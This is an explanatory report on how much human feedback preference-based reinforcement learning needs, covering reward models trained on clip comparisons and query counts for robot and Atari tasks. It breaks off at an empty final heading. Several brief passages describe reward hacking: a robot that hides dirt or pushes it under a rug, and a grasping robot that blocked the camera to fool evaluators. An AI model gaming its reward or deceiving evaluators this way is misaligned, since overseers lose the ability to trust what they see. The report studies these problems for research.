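# How Much Human Feedback Reinforcement Learning Needs, and How to Reduce It

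## Why human feedback is the scarce input in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program, called the agent, observes its surroundings, acts, and observes the result. It also receives numbers, called rewards, that measure how well it is doing. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to increase the total reward. Training is usually divided into episodes, each running from a starting situation to an end such as a lost game or a time limit. The record of what the agent observed and did during an episode is called a trajectory.

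*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a robot that cleans an office. One evening's cleaning could be an episode. The robot's camera images are its observations, the movements of its wheels and arm are its actions, and the policy maps observations to actions. The reward is harder to define because an office has no score like a video game's, which a computer can read automatically at every moment. Somebody has to write a program that computes a score or judge the robot's work in person.

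*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives four reasons why it is difficult to write a program that computes the reward. First, an agent may collect the reward without doing the task, known as reward hacking. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera shows no dirt may cover the dirt up. Second, a reward often has to guide the agent towards the goal as well as define the goal, and designers struggle to balance the two. Third, some outcomes, such as the death of a patient in a simulated cancer treatment, call for an infinite penalty. Standard algorithms can't handle infinite values, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite one. Fourth, when a task has several aims, someone must decide how much each aim matters relative to the others.

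A person could instead record demonstrations for the agent to learn from, but this works only for behaviour that people can perform. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's. Few people could steer such a robot through a backflip, though most would recognise one.

Human judgement therefore looks like the natural source of reward, but training would require too much of it. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games, a standard test bed, for 50 million time steps each, at 15 steps per second of play. Watching one agent learn one game would take about 926 hours, or 23 forty-hour working weeks. Scoring every step would take far longer. The contractors in these experiments took three to five seconds to compare two short clips, and at that pace 50 million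 judgements would take between 42,000 and 69,000 hours, or more than twenty working years.

Some earlier systems learned only during episodes in which a human trainer gave feedback. Christiano and colleagues considered this infeasible for Atari and prohibitively expensive even for the simplest tasks they studied. They estimated that the amount of feedback required had to fall by several orders of magnitude before people could train a modern agent.

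### Scalable oversight

Amodei and colleagues treated this shortage as part of a wider problem they called scalable oversight. Suppose the real objective for the cleaning robot is how happy the office's user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody can do that after every training episode, so training must rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks pleased on walking in or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. These proxies track the real objective imperfectly, which makes reward hacking worse. A robot rewarded for a floor without visible dirt can earn that reward by pushing the mess under the rug, which a thorough inspection would have caught.

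They proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a way to study the problem. The agent receives its reward on only a small fraction of time steps or episodes, but the experimenter still evaluates it on all of them. Chance may decide which episodes carry a reward. In the version that Amodei and colleagues found most interesting, the agent itself requests the reward where the information would help most, and the aim is to economise on both requests and total training time. (Other researchers have put an explicit price on each request.)

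The simplest response is to discard every episode without a reward and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest. If one episode in ten carries a reward, the agent then needs roughly ten times as much practice to collect the same information. A better method would also use the other nine. The agent can train a model to predict reward from the situations it has seen, then use those predictions where the true reward is missing, giving less weight to uncertain ones. It can also use episodes without a reward to learn how the world responds to actions, which requires no human time.

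The agent could also learn which proxies to trust, and when. In the office, the answer to "is the room clean?" might predict the detailed evaluation well, and a check for visible dirt might predict that answer. A few detailed evaluations could then support a large amount of training on these more easily obtained proxies. Amodei and colleagues argued that this arrangement would also discourage concealment, because hiding a mess breaks the link between the user's reaction and the true evaluation, and the agent needs that reaction as a signal. They offered no experiment to support this argument about incentives.

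They did suggest experiments, the easiest of which was to take a basic control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, provide the reward on a random 10% of episodes, and see whether the agent learned nearly as fast as when it was rewarded on every episode. Atari games would come next, followed by tasks with more complicated rewards, which a person might supply directly if the agent needed few enough of them. But 10% is still much too high for a person, because a tenth of the Atari practice is 93 hours.

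Amodei and colleagues imagined an Atari agent that needed only a few true rewards because it could read the score off the screen. A year later, Christiano and colleagues covered the score with a black rectangle to prevent this. They wanted the agent to work out the goal from the events of the game and from human choices between short clips, which they used to train a network to predict reward.

Lack of time is only one reason oversight is hard. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) distinguish mistakes people make through limited time, attention or care from poor judgements they make on difficult tasks even with full information and plenty of time. They class the careless mistakes as tractable, since better procedures could reduce them. They class the inability to judge difficult work as fundamental,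 because no improvement within the same framework would remove it, though they add that the boundary is soft. Research on feedback efficiency, the main subject of this report, addresses the lack of time. For example, anyone can see which of two simulated robots is running faster, so the aim is to reduce how often someone has to compare them.

### Counting the cost and judging the result

A simple account makes different methods comparable:

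human time = (number of queries × seconds per query) + time for instructions + time for demonstrations

A query is one question put to the human, and the recorded answer is its label. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, or 3.6 seconds each. They also told their Atari contractors to play the game for five minutes before judging it, which adds less than 2% to a five-hour job. If a better method cut the number of queries to 100, answering them would take six minutes, and the five minutes of preparation would nearly double the total time. Reducing queries therefore can't bring human time below the preparation time, whatever the learning algorithm.

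The account omits the time spent writing the contractors' instructions and any time contractors spent waiting for clips. The instructions told them to wait a minute and refresh the page if the server ran out. The account also measures hours, which are only a rough guide to money because an hour of a specialist's time costs more than an hour of a contractor's.

The five hours of feedback cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the day of rented computing that trained the agent cost roughly $25. Christiano and colleagues concluded from this comparison that reducing the number of queries further was already bringing diminishing returns. That conclusion holds for tasks like theirs, where an untrained person can answer in a few seconds, but it weakens quickly where each answer takes minutes or requires an expert.

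A low cost means little unless the resulting behaviour is acceptable, and Christiano and colleagues defined two tests for that. One applies to tasks whose true reward is known, such as a game with a score. The experimenter hides the reward from the agent during training and uses it afterwards to grade the result. Formally, write *r*(*o*, *a*) for the reward of taking action *a* after observation *o*. Human preferences are "generated by" *r* if the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 whenever

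Σ *r*(*o*¹, *a*¹) > Σ *r*(*o*², *a*²),

where each sum runs over all the steps of a clip. If the person's choices follow this rule, an agent that has learned well from them should also collect a high total of *r*. Ideally it comes close to an agent that trained on *r* directly.

The other test is for goals that have no reward function, such as a backflip. The experimenter states the goal in ordinary language, a person judges how well the agent's behaviour fulfils it, and the researchers publish videos so that others can judge it too. Human feedback is useful for these goals, but the result is one person's judgment and is hard to compare across methods. Comparison with an agent trained on the true reward gives a reproducible number, but it requires tasks that already have a reward function and so don't need human feedback.

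### Preference elicitation before 2017

Researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores well before anyone tried it on Atari. Finding out what someone wants by asking them chosen questions is called preference elicitation. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) wanted to apply it to swarms of robots, where the desired behaviour is defined for the whole swarm and an expert can neither write a reward for an individual robot nor demonstrate what it should do.

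In their method the agent performs a complete trajectory, and the expert says whether it beats the best one so far. The program describes each trajectory by a list of numbers **u**, the share of time that the agent spent in each of several kinds of situation, and estimates the expert's satisfaction as a weighted sum, ⟨**w**, **u**⟩. Christiano and colleagues later described such features as hand-coded, but in APRIL the program formed them itself by clustering the robot's sensor and motor readings. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights **w**. To choose the next trajectory, the program looks for a high expected value of

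max(⟨**w**, **u**⟩, ⟨**w**, **u**\*⟩)

over the weights that remain, where **u**\* is the best trajectory so far. A candidate does well on this measure if the expert might like it much better than the current favourite, even when that is far from certain. The exact calculation is intractable, so the program approximates it.

Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on two small problems: driving a car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. On each problem, APRIL needed about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning needed fewer rounds, about seven for the car and two for the drug, but it started with a demonstration of the finished task, while APRIL had none and received one bit of information per ranking.

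In the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, had an expert compare two short runs from the same starting point, often only ten time steps long, and choose the one closer to the behaviour they had in mind. The program kept a probability distribution over policies, updated it after each answer, and favoured questions likely to change it most. On the same car problem, 50 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 500 random ones. On a swinging two-link robot, however, 25 random questions were already enough, so careful selection could save little. The method also relied on hand-chosen features and on a simulator that could start from any situation the program selected.

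Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) observed in *Programming by Feedback* that short snippets require someone to know which starting situations are worth examining, while long demonstrations tire the expert and make mistakes more likely. They kept the long demonstrations and added a model of human error, in which a wrong answer becomes more likely as the two options get closer in quality. Their method learned to balance a pole on a cart after two interactions on average, compared with about 15 with Wilson and colleagues' method, and to ride a simulated bicycle after 15, compared with about 20. A small humanoid robot learned to reach a target pose in 10 interactions when the task had 13 states, and in 24 when it had 20.

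These figures are a poor guide to how much time a person would need to give feedback. A successful bicycle ride in the 2014 experiments lasted 30,000 time steps, whereas Wilson and colleagues showed snippets of 300 steps, a few seconds of riding. In both 2012 papers, the expert was a program, not a person. The counts measure how much information the algorithms needed, but they don't measure how long a person would have taken to provide it or how often that person would have been wrong.

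According to Wirth and colleagues, this was typical of the field. Most methods assumed that satisfaction was a weighted sum of known features, and nearly all the tests used toy problems in which the answers came from a known reward. One exception in the survey is a chess program that learned from 2.12 million preferences extracted from annotators' notes in databases of professional games. It approached the quality of a near-optimal handmade evaluation function, using only 15 features. The annotators had already written the notes, so the program needed no new answers from people.

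Christiano and colleagues moved to simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and to games that the agent saw only as images, with no hand-made features. They asked people about clips of one to two seconds, whereas Akrour and colleagues had asked about whole trajectories. By their own comparison, they collected about a hundred times as many answers as Akrour and colleagues, using less than ten times as much human time.

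## How comparisons of short clips train a reward model

Christiano and colleagues trained two neural networks side by side, the agent's policy and a reward model. The reward model takes in an observation and an action and outputs a number estimating how good that moment of behaviour is. It learns from human answers, and the policy learns from its estimates. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, describe this as learning the goal separately from the behaviour that achieves it.

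### The training loop

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulator and produces trajectories. The reward model scores every step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total score.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips out of those trajectories and sends them to a person, who says which clip is better.
3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit the answers collected so far.

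In the Atari experiments, the reward model trained while the agent trained, typically processing one label for every ten steps the agent took. It used only the latest 3,000 labels, so that labels for the agent's current behaviour kept enough weight as the total grew. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, instead alternated between training the agent and training the reward model. The agent trained for 100,000 steps with a fixed reward model, the reward model then trained on the enlarged set of labels, and the cycle repeated 500 times.

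The policy and the reward model both start out random, so the policy could learn something bad from the untrained reward model and never recover. To reduce this risk in Atari, Christiano and colleagues collected 500 comparisons of random play and trained the reward model for 200 passes through its data before the policy began to learn.

The learning algorithm uses the reward model's output like any other reward, except that this reward changes during training. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and still work when the reward changes. On the robot tasks, they also tuned a bonus for varied actions so that the agent would keep exploring as the reward changed. Ibarz and colleagues later had comparable success with deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each available action, so the approach does not depend on one learning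 algorithm.

### The four possible answers

The person can answer that the left clip is better, the right clip is better, the two tie, or they "can't tell". Each answer takes one press of an arrow key. Contractors were told to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in it, giving an agent no credit for having more lives left or being on a more advanced level.

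This rule matters because the reward model has to predict each choice from the events in the two clips. The clips usually start from different situations, and a contractor who favored an agent for its earlier successes would have made a choice that those events could not explain.

The program records each answer as two numbers, μ(1) and μ(2), which divide the preference between clip 1 and clip 2, and stores them with the clips. "Left" becomes (1, 0), "right" becomes (0, 1), and a tie becomes (0.5, 0.5). If the answer is "can't tell", the program discards the comparison.

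One of the robot tasks, balancing a pendulum, shows how "tie" differs from "can't tell". If the pendulum has fallen over in both clips, the contractor should answer "tie", which trains the reward model to rate the clips about equally. If the pendulum is off the edge of the screen, the contractor may have to answer "can't tell", which takes the same few seconds but adds nothing to the reward model's training.

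### From rewards to choices: the Bradley-Terry model

The answers contain no rewards, so the program needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives every item a score and derives the probability of each choice from the difference between two scores. The gap between two chess players' Elo ratings similarly estimates how likely one is to beat the other. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) still calls Bradley-Terry the predominant approach.

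A clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards of its steps. Write *R*₁ and *R*₂ for the two sums. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

*P*(1) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)),

and *P*(2) = 1 − *P*(1). Equal sums give a probability of 0.5. Because the sum weights every step equally, the formula assumes that the person does not care when in the clip something good happens.

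Training then looks for rewards that make the recorded answers probable. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one answer is

loss = −[μ(1) ln *P*(1) + μ(2) ln *P*(2)].

If the person picked clip 1, the loss reduces to −ln *P*(1), which is close to zero when the model gave that choice a high probability and large when the probability was low. The program adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over all stored answers.

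Suppose the rewards sum to 3 for the left clip and 1 for the right clip. The probability that the person prefers the left clip is exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(1)), or 0.88.

Christiano and colleagues made one correction to this figure. According to the plain formula, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the difference between two clips grows. In practice, people press the wrong key at a fairly constant rate, however obvious the right answer is. The program therefore assumes a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which Ibarz and colleagues write as

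*P*′ = 0.9 *P* + 0.05.

In the example, 0.88 becomes 0.84, and the possible answers have these losses:

| Answer | Stored label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Left is better | (1, 0) | 0.17 |
| Right is better | (0, 1) | 1.85 |
| Tie | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.01 |
| Can't tell | none | none |

An answer of "right" produces the largest loss and so the strongest correction. Training lowers the rewards in the left clip and raises those in the right one. A tie also pulls the two clips' summed rewards together. The loss on a tie is at least 0.69, which it reaches when the model predicts an even chance, so a large total loss may only mean that many pairs were ties.

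The allowance for random answers limits the damage when a person presses the wrong key. If the sums differed by 10, such a mistake would produce a loss of 10 without the allowance and 3 with it. The slope of the loss matters more, because it determines how much an answer changes the reward model. At a difference of 10, the allowance cuts the slope from almost 1 to less than 0.001, so the mistake has practically no effect. The allowance also weakens the response to answers that are surprising but intended. For the answer "right" in the worked example, the slope falls from 0.88 to 0.60.

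Labeling a tie half-and-half is a shortcut, since the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't allow for ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use an extension from 1967 that gives ties their own probability. They calculated that the ordinary formula underestimates differences in reward when people who see a tie have to choose anyway and do so at random. A half-and-half label has the same average effect as a random choice, so the calculation applies to it too. The distortion is minor unless ties are very common. If people call a third of evenly matched pairs a tie, a true difference of 2 is estimated as 1.83, and small differences shrink by up to 11%. If they call two thirds of them a tie, small differences shrink by up to 44%.

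A label also does not show which moment decided the choice. An Atari clip has 25 steps, and the label applies to the sum of their rewards, so training on it shifts the predicted reward of every step equally. If the agent shot an enemy ship at step 12, the model can only isolate that event by training on many clips, with and without hits. Ibarz and colleagues found that learned rewards tracked the true score better over 1,000 steps than over 25. In some games, agents could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong moment.

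### Fitting a network to so few labels

The reward model for the robot tasks has two layers of 64 units. The connections between those layers alone have 4,096 adjustable weights, while no robot task used more than 1,400 labels. A network of this size can fit every label by relying on accidental details of the clips, and then score new clips wrongly. Christiano and colleagues added several safeguards against this problem, which is called overfitting.

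Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models instead of one. Each trained on its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement, so some labels appeared more than once and others not at all. They put the three outputs on a common scale and averaged them. Where labels are scarce, each model makes different errors, and averaging cancels some of them. They also used disagreement among the models to choose which pairs of clips to ask people to compare. Ibarz and colleagues found that choosing pairs this way worked no better than choosing at random and slowed training, so they went back to a single model.

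For each model, 1/e of the labels (about 37%) were used only for testing. With 700 labels, this means the model never learns directly from roughly 260 of them. That is a large share to set aside when labels are scarce, but a model that has merely memorised its training labels will predict them perfectly, and only a test on other labels reveals the problem.

The program also used the held-out labels to adjust a penalty on large weights, known as ℓ₂ regularisation, which favours simpler explanations of the data. It aimed to keep the loss on held-out labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on training labels. It increased the penalty when the ratio was higher, which is a sign of memorising, and decreased it when the ratio was lower, which suggests that the penalty was too strong. A fixed penalty would be hard to choose because the number of labels grows throughout training. For Atari, which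 has image inputs, Christiano and colleagues also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Ibarz and colleagues added random noise to the images.

Finally, the program rescaled the predicted rewards to an average of zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Comparisons don't determine the scale of the reward, but reinforcement learning is very sensitive to it. Ibarz and colleagues repeated the rescaling every 100,000 steps and described it as important for stable training.

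### Why this saves human time

Each answer compares two clips, but the reward model scores every step the agent takes, including those nobody watched, so most of the practice takes computing time but no human time. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a person taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip by giving about 900 answers in less than an hour, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of experience. At 1.5 seconds each, the 1,800 clips contain 45 minutes of behaviour, about 1% of the total. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, the largest set of labels covered at most 340,000 of 50 million steps, or 0.7%. Leike and colleagues put the share at around 0.1%.

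How much human feedback a reward model saves depends on how well it generalises. Once it has learned from some clips of Pong that getting the ball past the opponent's paddle is good, it can reward every later point without more human feedback. Its scores become unreliable when the agent reaches situations unlike any in the labelled clips, so the human has to keep comparing new clips as the policy changes.

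### What a comparison cannot convey

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss, or 1.6 bits if "tie" is also allowed. If each of the 900 answers used to train the backflip picked a side, together they contained at most 900 bits, or 113 bytes, the size of a short text message. Mistakes lower the maximum, to 0.71 bits per answer if 5% are wrong. Predictable answers also carry less information, so the choice of question matters. When the model already gives one answer a probability of 0.88, the reply adds at most about half a bit on average. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that a person supplies only a few hundred bits per hour by comparing clips, and considered this an inefficient use of human time.

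Comparisons also don't determine the zero point of the reward. The two clips are equally long, so adding 5 to the reward of every step changes neither the difference between the sums nor the predicted choice. Such a constant would matter if episodes could end early, because an agent that earned 5 points per step just for continuing would try to prolong them. Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings because an episode that stops when the robot falls reveals that falling is bad. This also made every episode equally long, so the constant is harmless.

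The scale is harder to determine. Doubling every reward leaves all clips in the same order but raises the probability in the worked example from 0.88 to 0.98, so how often people contradict themselves could in principle reveal the scale. But a careless person with strong preferences and a careful person with weak ones can give the same pattern of answers.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited comparisons could reveal about the reward. If people's mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with a known level of noise, how often they choose each clip shows how much the two rewards differ. These noisy answers reveal more than perfect ones, which show only how the clips rank. Measuring how often people choose each clip requires many judgments of the same pair, but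 Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, point out that large-scale training normally shows each pair only once.

A single label therefore doesn't show how strong a preference is. Ibarz and colleagues give the example of rewards of 10, 11 and 100, where comparing 10 with 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 with 100. To learn the difference, the model needs comparisons with clips whose reward lies between 11 and 100. For instance, a clip with two 10-point events is worth 20, so it beats the 11-point clip and loses to the 100-point clip. Those two labels show that 11 is less than twice 10 and that 100 is more. But the agent has to produce such clips, and the program has to pair them with the others.

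Pukdee and colleagues similarly found that the accuracy of a ranking depends on how well the comparisons are linked. If people only compare standing robots with other standing robots and fallen robots with other fallen ones, no answer directly shows that standing is better. In tests on 16 artificial items, poorly linked comparisons reliably coincided with inaccurate rankings, though well-linked comparisons did not guarantee accurate ones.

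The strength of a preference matters most when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one action always earns 11, while another earns 100 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second is better on average, but it would be worse if the 100 were a 12, even though the outcomes would rank in the same order. In the Atari game Seaquest, Ibarz and colleagues found that comparisons failed to capture how much more the agent earned by collecting divers and bringing them to the surface than by shooting enemies. They gave this as one of two reasons for the low scores of the agent, which never learned to surface. An agent can still learn to play well when some of this information is lost, as one did in the racing game Enduro. The reward model there could not separate many clips that differed by a point or so, but it detected important events such as crashes.

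Comparisons don't record how strongly a person prefers one option, so Kaufmann and colleagues tried to infer this from other signals. When they used agreement among four annotators on a set of human judgements about text, their method matched ordinary training on one benchmark with about 30% fewer pairs. Measuring agreement, though, requires several people to answer the same question. Response times require no extra answers, and quick answers often indicate strong preferences, but using response times did not help on the same data.

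An even split of answers is ambiguous too. The options may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that is hard to see (Xing, 2026, *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*). The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward. The "can't tell" button separates them only when people realise they are missing something.

Collecting more answers does not necessarily solve this problem. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B and B is better than C, but the difference between B and C is much easier to see. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The majority is right about each pair, yet the Bradley-Terry model ranks B above A because B's frequent wins over C raise its score too far. Xing found similar inconsistencies in human votes on chatbot answers, though differences in voters' tastes could also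 produce them.

When people misjudge video clips, changing what they see may help. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. In other robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues changed the task itself, removing the standard penalty on large joint forces because people cannot see forces in a clip.

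## How many queries locomotion and Atari tasks have needed

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), Paul Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. In 2017, he and his colleagues published experiments in which they trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks, seven Atari games and three behaviours that had no standard reward function. Each agent needed between about half an hour and a working day of human time.

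For tasks with a known reward, the experimenters compared the human-trained agent with agents trained directly on the true reward and agents trained by a simulated overseer. The simulated overseer is a program that answers each query by picking the clip with the higher true reward. Its answers are free and contain no careless mistakes, so the experimenters could vary how many they used and repeat each run several times.

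| Task | Human queries | Human time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | 35–58 minutes each | Close to training on the true reward |
| Backflip by a one-legged robot | 900 | Under an hour | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Cheetah robot running on one leg | 800 | Under an hour | Moves forward on one leg |
| Keeping level with traffic in Enduro | About 1,300 | 65–108 minutes | Level with other cars for much of the episode |
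| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | 4.6–7.6 hours each | Mixed: failure on Qbert, better than the true reward on Enduro |

The time ranges in the table are the number of queries multiplied by the contractors' average of three to five seconds per answer. Christiano and colleagues put the total at 30 minutes to five hours. Five hours for 5,500 answers is 3.3 seconds each, near the fast end of that range. In their introduction, they give the lower limit as fifteen minutes, but 700 answers in that time would mean 1.3 seconds each, less than the length of a clip.

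### Eight simulated robots

The robot tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and come from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test problems. Five are strictly locomotion tasks, in which a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged ant, a cheetah or a swimmer has to travel to the right. In the other three, an arm reaches for a red dot, a cart balances a pendulum, and a cart balances a double pendulum. Christiano and colleagues included the single pendulum because it was about as complex as the tasks in earlier research.

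Contractors received a short rule for each task. For the hopper, they had to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further right, and consider its height only if the two clips were roughly tied. For the arm, they had to prefer a clip in which it stayed at a medium distance from the dot over one in which it was close for half the clip and far for the rest. Such rules help contractors give the same answer to the same pair.

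In all eight tasks, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched the average performance of agents trained on the true reward, though their training was less stable and their results varied more between runs. The 700 pairs of 1.5-second clips totalled 35 minutes of behaviour.

With 1,400 simulated labels, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This is surprising, because the simulated overseer's answers contain no information that the true reward lacks. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was better "shaped", meaning that it gave the agent more guidance on the way to the goal. A reward model tends to assign positive reward to any behaviour that usually comes just before high reward. The conference version of the paper adds two other possible explanations, which are small changes in the relative scale of the rewards and the bonus for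 varied actions.

Depending on the task, 700 human answers were as useful as roughly 350 to 700 simulated ones.

The ant task was an exception, because human answers clearly beat simulated ones. The experimenters' rule for the contractors put standing upright first and speed second. The standard reward also includes a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful to the agent. The advantage seems to come from the rule given to the contractors, and a simulated overseer that followed it might have done as well.

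The comparison between human and simulated labels is also rough because each curve for simulated labels averages five runs, while each human result is a single run. Training on learned rewards varied a good deal from run to run. One author labelled the arm and cheetah clips because time was short. On the hopper, a contractor departed from the labelling schedule and progress was irregular.

More recent results also show a modest gap between simulated and human labels, which varies by task. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a method that learns only from recordings of behaviour. On three sets of hopper and walker recordings, the average score was 93.4 with simulated labels and 86.5 with human labels. Human labels gave a slightly higher score on the hopper set and lower scores on both walker sets, where the largest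 drop was from 108.1 to 90.8. On four robot-arm tasks, where the human labels came from four people outside robotics, the averages were almost identical at 67.6 and 67.2. These scores compare final performance and don't measure how many more human labels would close the gap.

Simulated robot tasks can take far more than 700 queries. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports that earlier methods had needed up to 50,000 simulated queries to solve some tasks in Meta-World, a benchmark in which a robot arm performs tasks such as opening a door or a drawer. A person taking 3.6 seconds per query would need 50 hours to answer 50,000, about seventy times as long as for one of the 2017 robot tasks.

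### Behaviours without a reward function

Christiano and colleagues answered the queries for the three new behaviours themselves, so these counts come from people who knew the system well.

The best known is the backflip, which the hopper could repeat, landing upright each time, after the 900 answers described earlier. (By 2021 a newer method needed only 50 queries for a backflip.)

For comparison, OpenAI researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick. The result was

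reward = *b* × (1 + 0.3*h* + 0.1*v* + 0.05*s*),

where *b* is the speed of backward rotation, *h* is the robot's height, *s* is its backward speed, and *v* measures how hard the joints are pushing in the direction they already move. The robot trained on this formula did manage to flip, but the researchers judged its movement much less elegant than that of the robot trained on human answers. Feedback took less than half as much human time here and gave a better result. The comparison covers one behaviour and one attempt at a formula, and the people who judged the elegance had built the feedback system.

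The cheetah robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 answers, also in under an hour. In the racing game Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 answers to drive alongside other cars instead of overtaking them. Contractors were told to accept an empty road but mark down both passing and being passed. The agent stayed almost exactly level with moving cars for a substantial part of each episode, although changes in the background disrupted this behavior.

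The GitHub user mrahtz later reproduced the Enduro result with a simpler version of the method and a shortened game in which the weather did not change. It took about two and a half hours in total. Collecting the first 500 answers took about an hour, pretraining the reward model on them took half an hour, and training the agent took another hour, during which the person kept answering. Labelling speed was the main bottleneck, because the same training took only half an hour with saved answers.

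By the end of the reproduction, the person had judged clips that covered nearly the full range of positions a car could have on the track. So few answers may have been enough because the reward model memorised what was good in each position, with little need to generalise. If so, the count of about 1,300 would be a poor guide to games with more varied situations.

### Seven Atari games

In the Atari experiments, people answered 5,500 queries per game. The number of simulated queries is less clear, because the counts given in the text of the paper, 350, 700 and 1,400, must be a mistake. They are the same as the counts for the robots, and the conference version repeats them. But the paper's next sentences describe results on BeamRider and Pong with "only 3,300" simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues also write that human answers often did as well as simulated feedback that used 40% fewer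 labels, and 40% less than 5,500 is 3,300. In their 2018 follow-up, Ibarz and colleagues list the earlier scores under 3,300 and 5,500 labels.

The table rounds those scores for simulated labels and lists them next to the average score of an expert game tester whose play Ibarz and colleagues used. Space Invaders is missing because their follow-up did not include it.

| Game | 3,300 simulated labels | 5,500 simulated labels | Expert tester |
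|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 38 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 641 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | −8 |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 74,374 |

**Pong and BeamRider** were the easiest. With 3,300 simulated labels, agents matched or came close to agents trained on the true score, and another 2,200 labels made no visible difference. A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, with a maximum of 21, so a score of 20 is almost perfect.

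**Seaquest and Qbert** took longer, but simulated feedback eventually brought both near the level of training on the true score. On Qbert, the extra 2,200 labels more than doubled the agent's score. On Seaquest, the agent's 1,200 points were less than 2% of the tester's average. Better labels alone would not have produced a good Seaquest player, because the learning algorithm did poorly even with the true score.

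On **Space Invaders and Breakout**, agents never matched those trained on the true score. They still improved, often passing the first level of Space Invaders and scoring about 20 on Breakout, or 50 "with enough labels". Breakout scores were about 20 with both 3,300 and 5,500 labels, so at least one simulated run probably used more than 5,500.

Leike and colleagues judge the Breakout results more harshly, saying the system "failed to work at all" on Breakout and Qbert. They were probably describing the runs with human labels, because the system worked well on Qbert with simulated labels.

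Qbert is the clearest failure of human feedback in these experiments. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks, changing their colours while avoiding enemies and the edge. With 5,500 human answers, the agent never learned to beat the first level, whereas with the same number of simulated answers it scored 13,000 points. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to evaluate. A simulated overseer avoids this difficulty because it reads the score. Ibarz and colleagues later found some support for this explanation, as human answers about short clips did not reflect whether the agent had changed one block or two.

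On **Enduro**, by contrast, human labels worked better than simulated ones. Agents trained on simulated labels scored zero, because a beginner acting at random almost never overtakes another car and so rarely earns any reward. Agents trained on the true score with the same algorithm struggled for the same reason. People tended to prefer any clip in which the car made progress towards passing another, and the agent trained on their labels could learn from this partial progress. It outperformed the agent trained on the true score and did about as well as deep Q-learning, a different algorithm better suited to this game. Leike and colleagues called the human-trained agent's results superhuman.

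On most of the other games, human answers did as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse. If it takes 5,500 human answers to match 3,300 simulated ones, people must give 2,200 more answers, which takes 2.2 hours at 3.6 seconds each. Christiano and colleagues suggested three possible causes: people make mistakes, contractors working on the same run may judge by different standards, and contractors worked at uneven times, so many labels could fall within a short period of training and cover only a narrow range of behaviour. Better organisation could reduce the last two problems without more questions. As with the robots, each human result comes from a single run, while the simulated results here are averages of three runs.

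### Hours, steps and dollars

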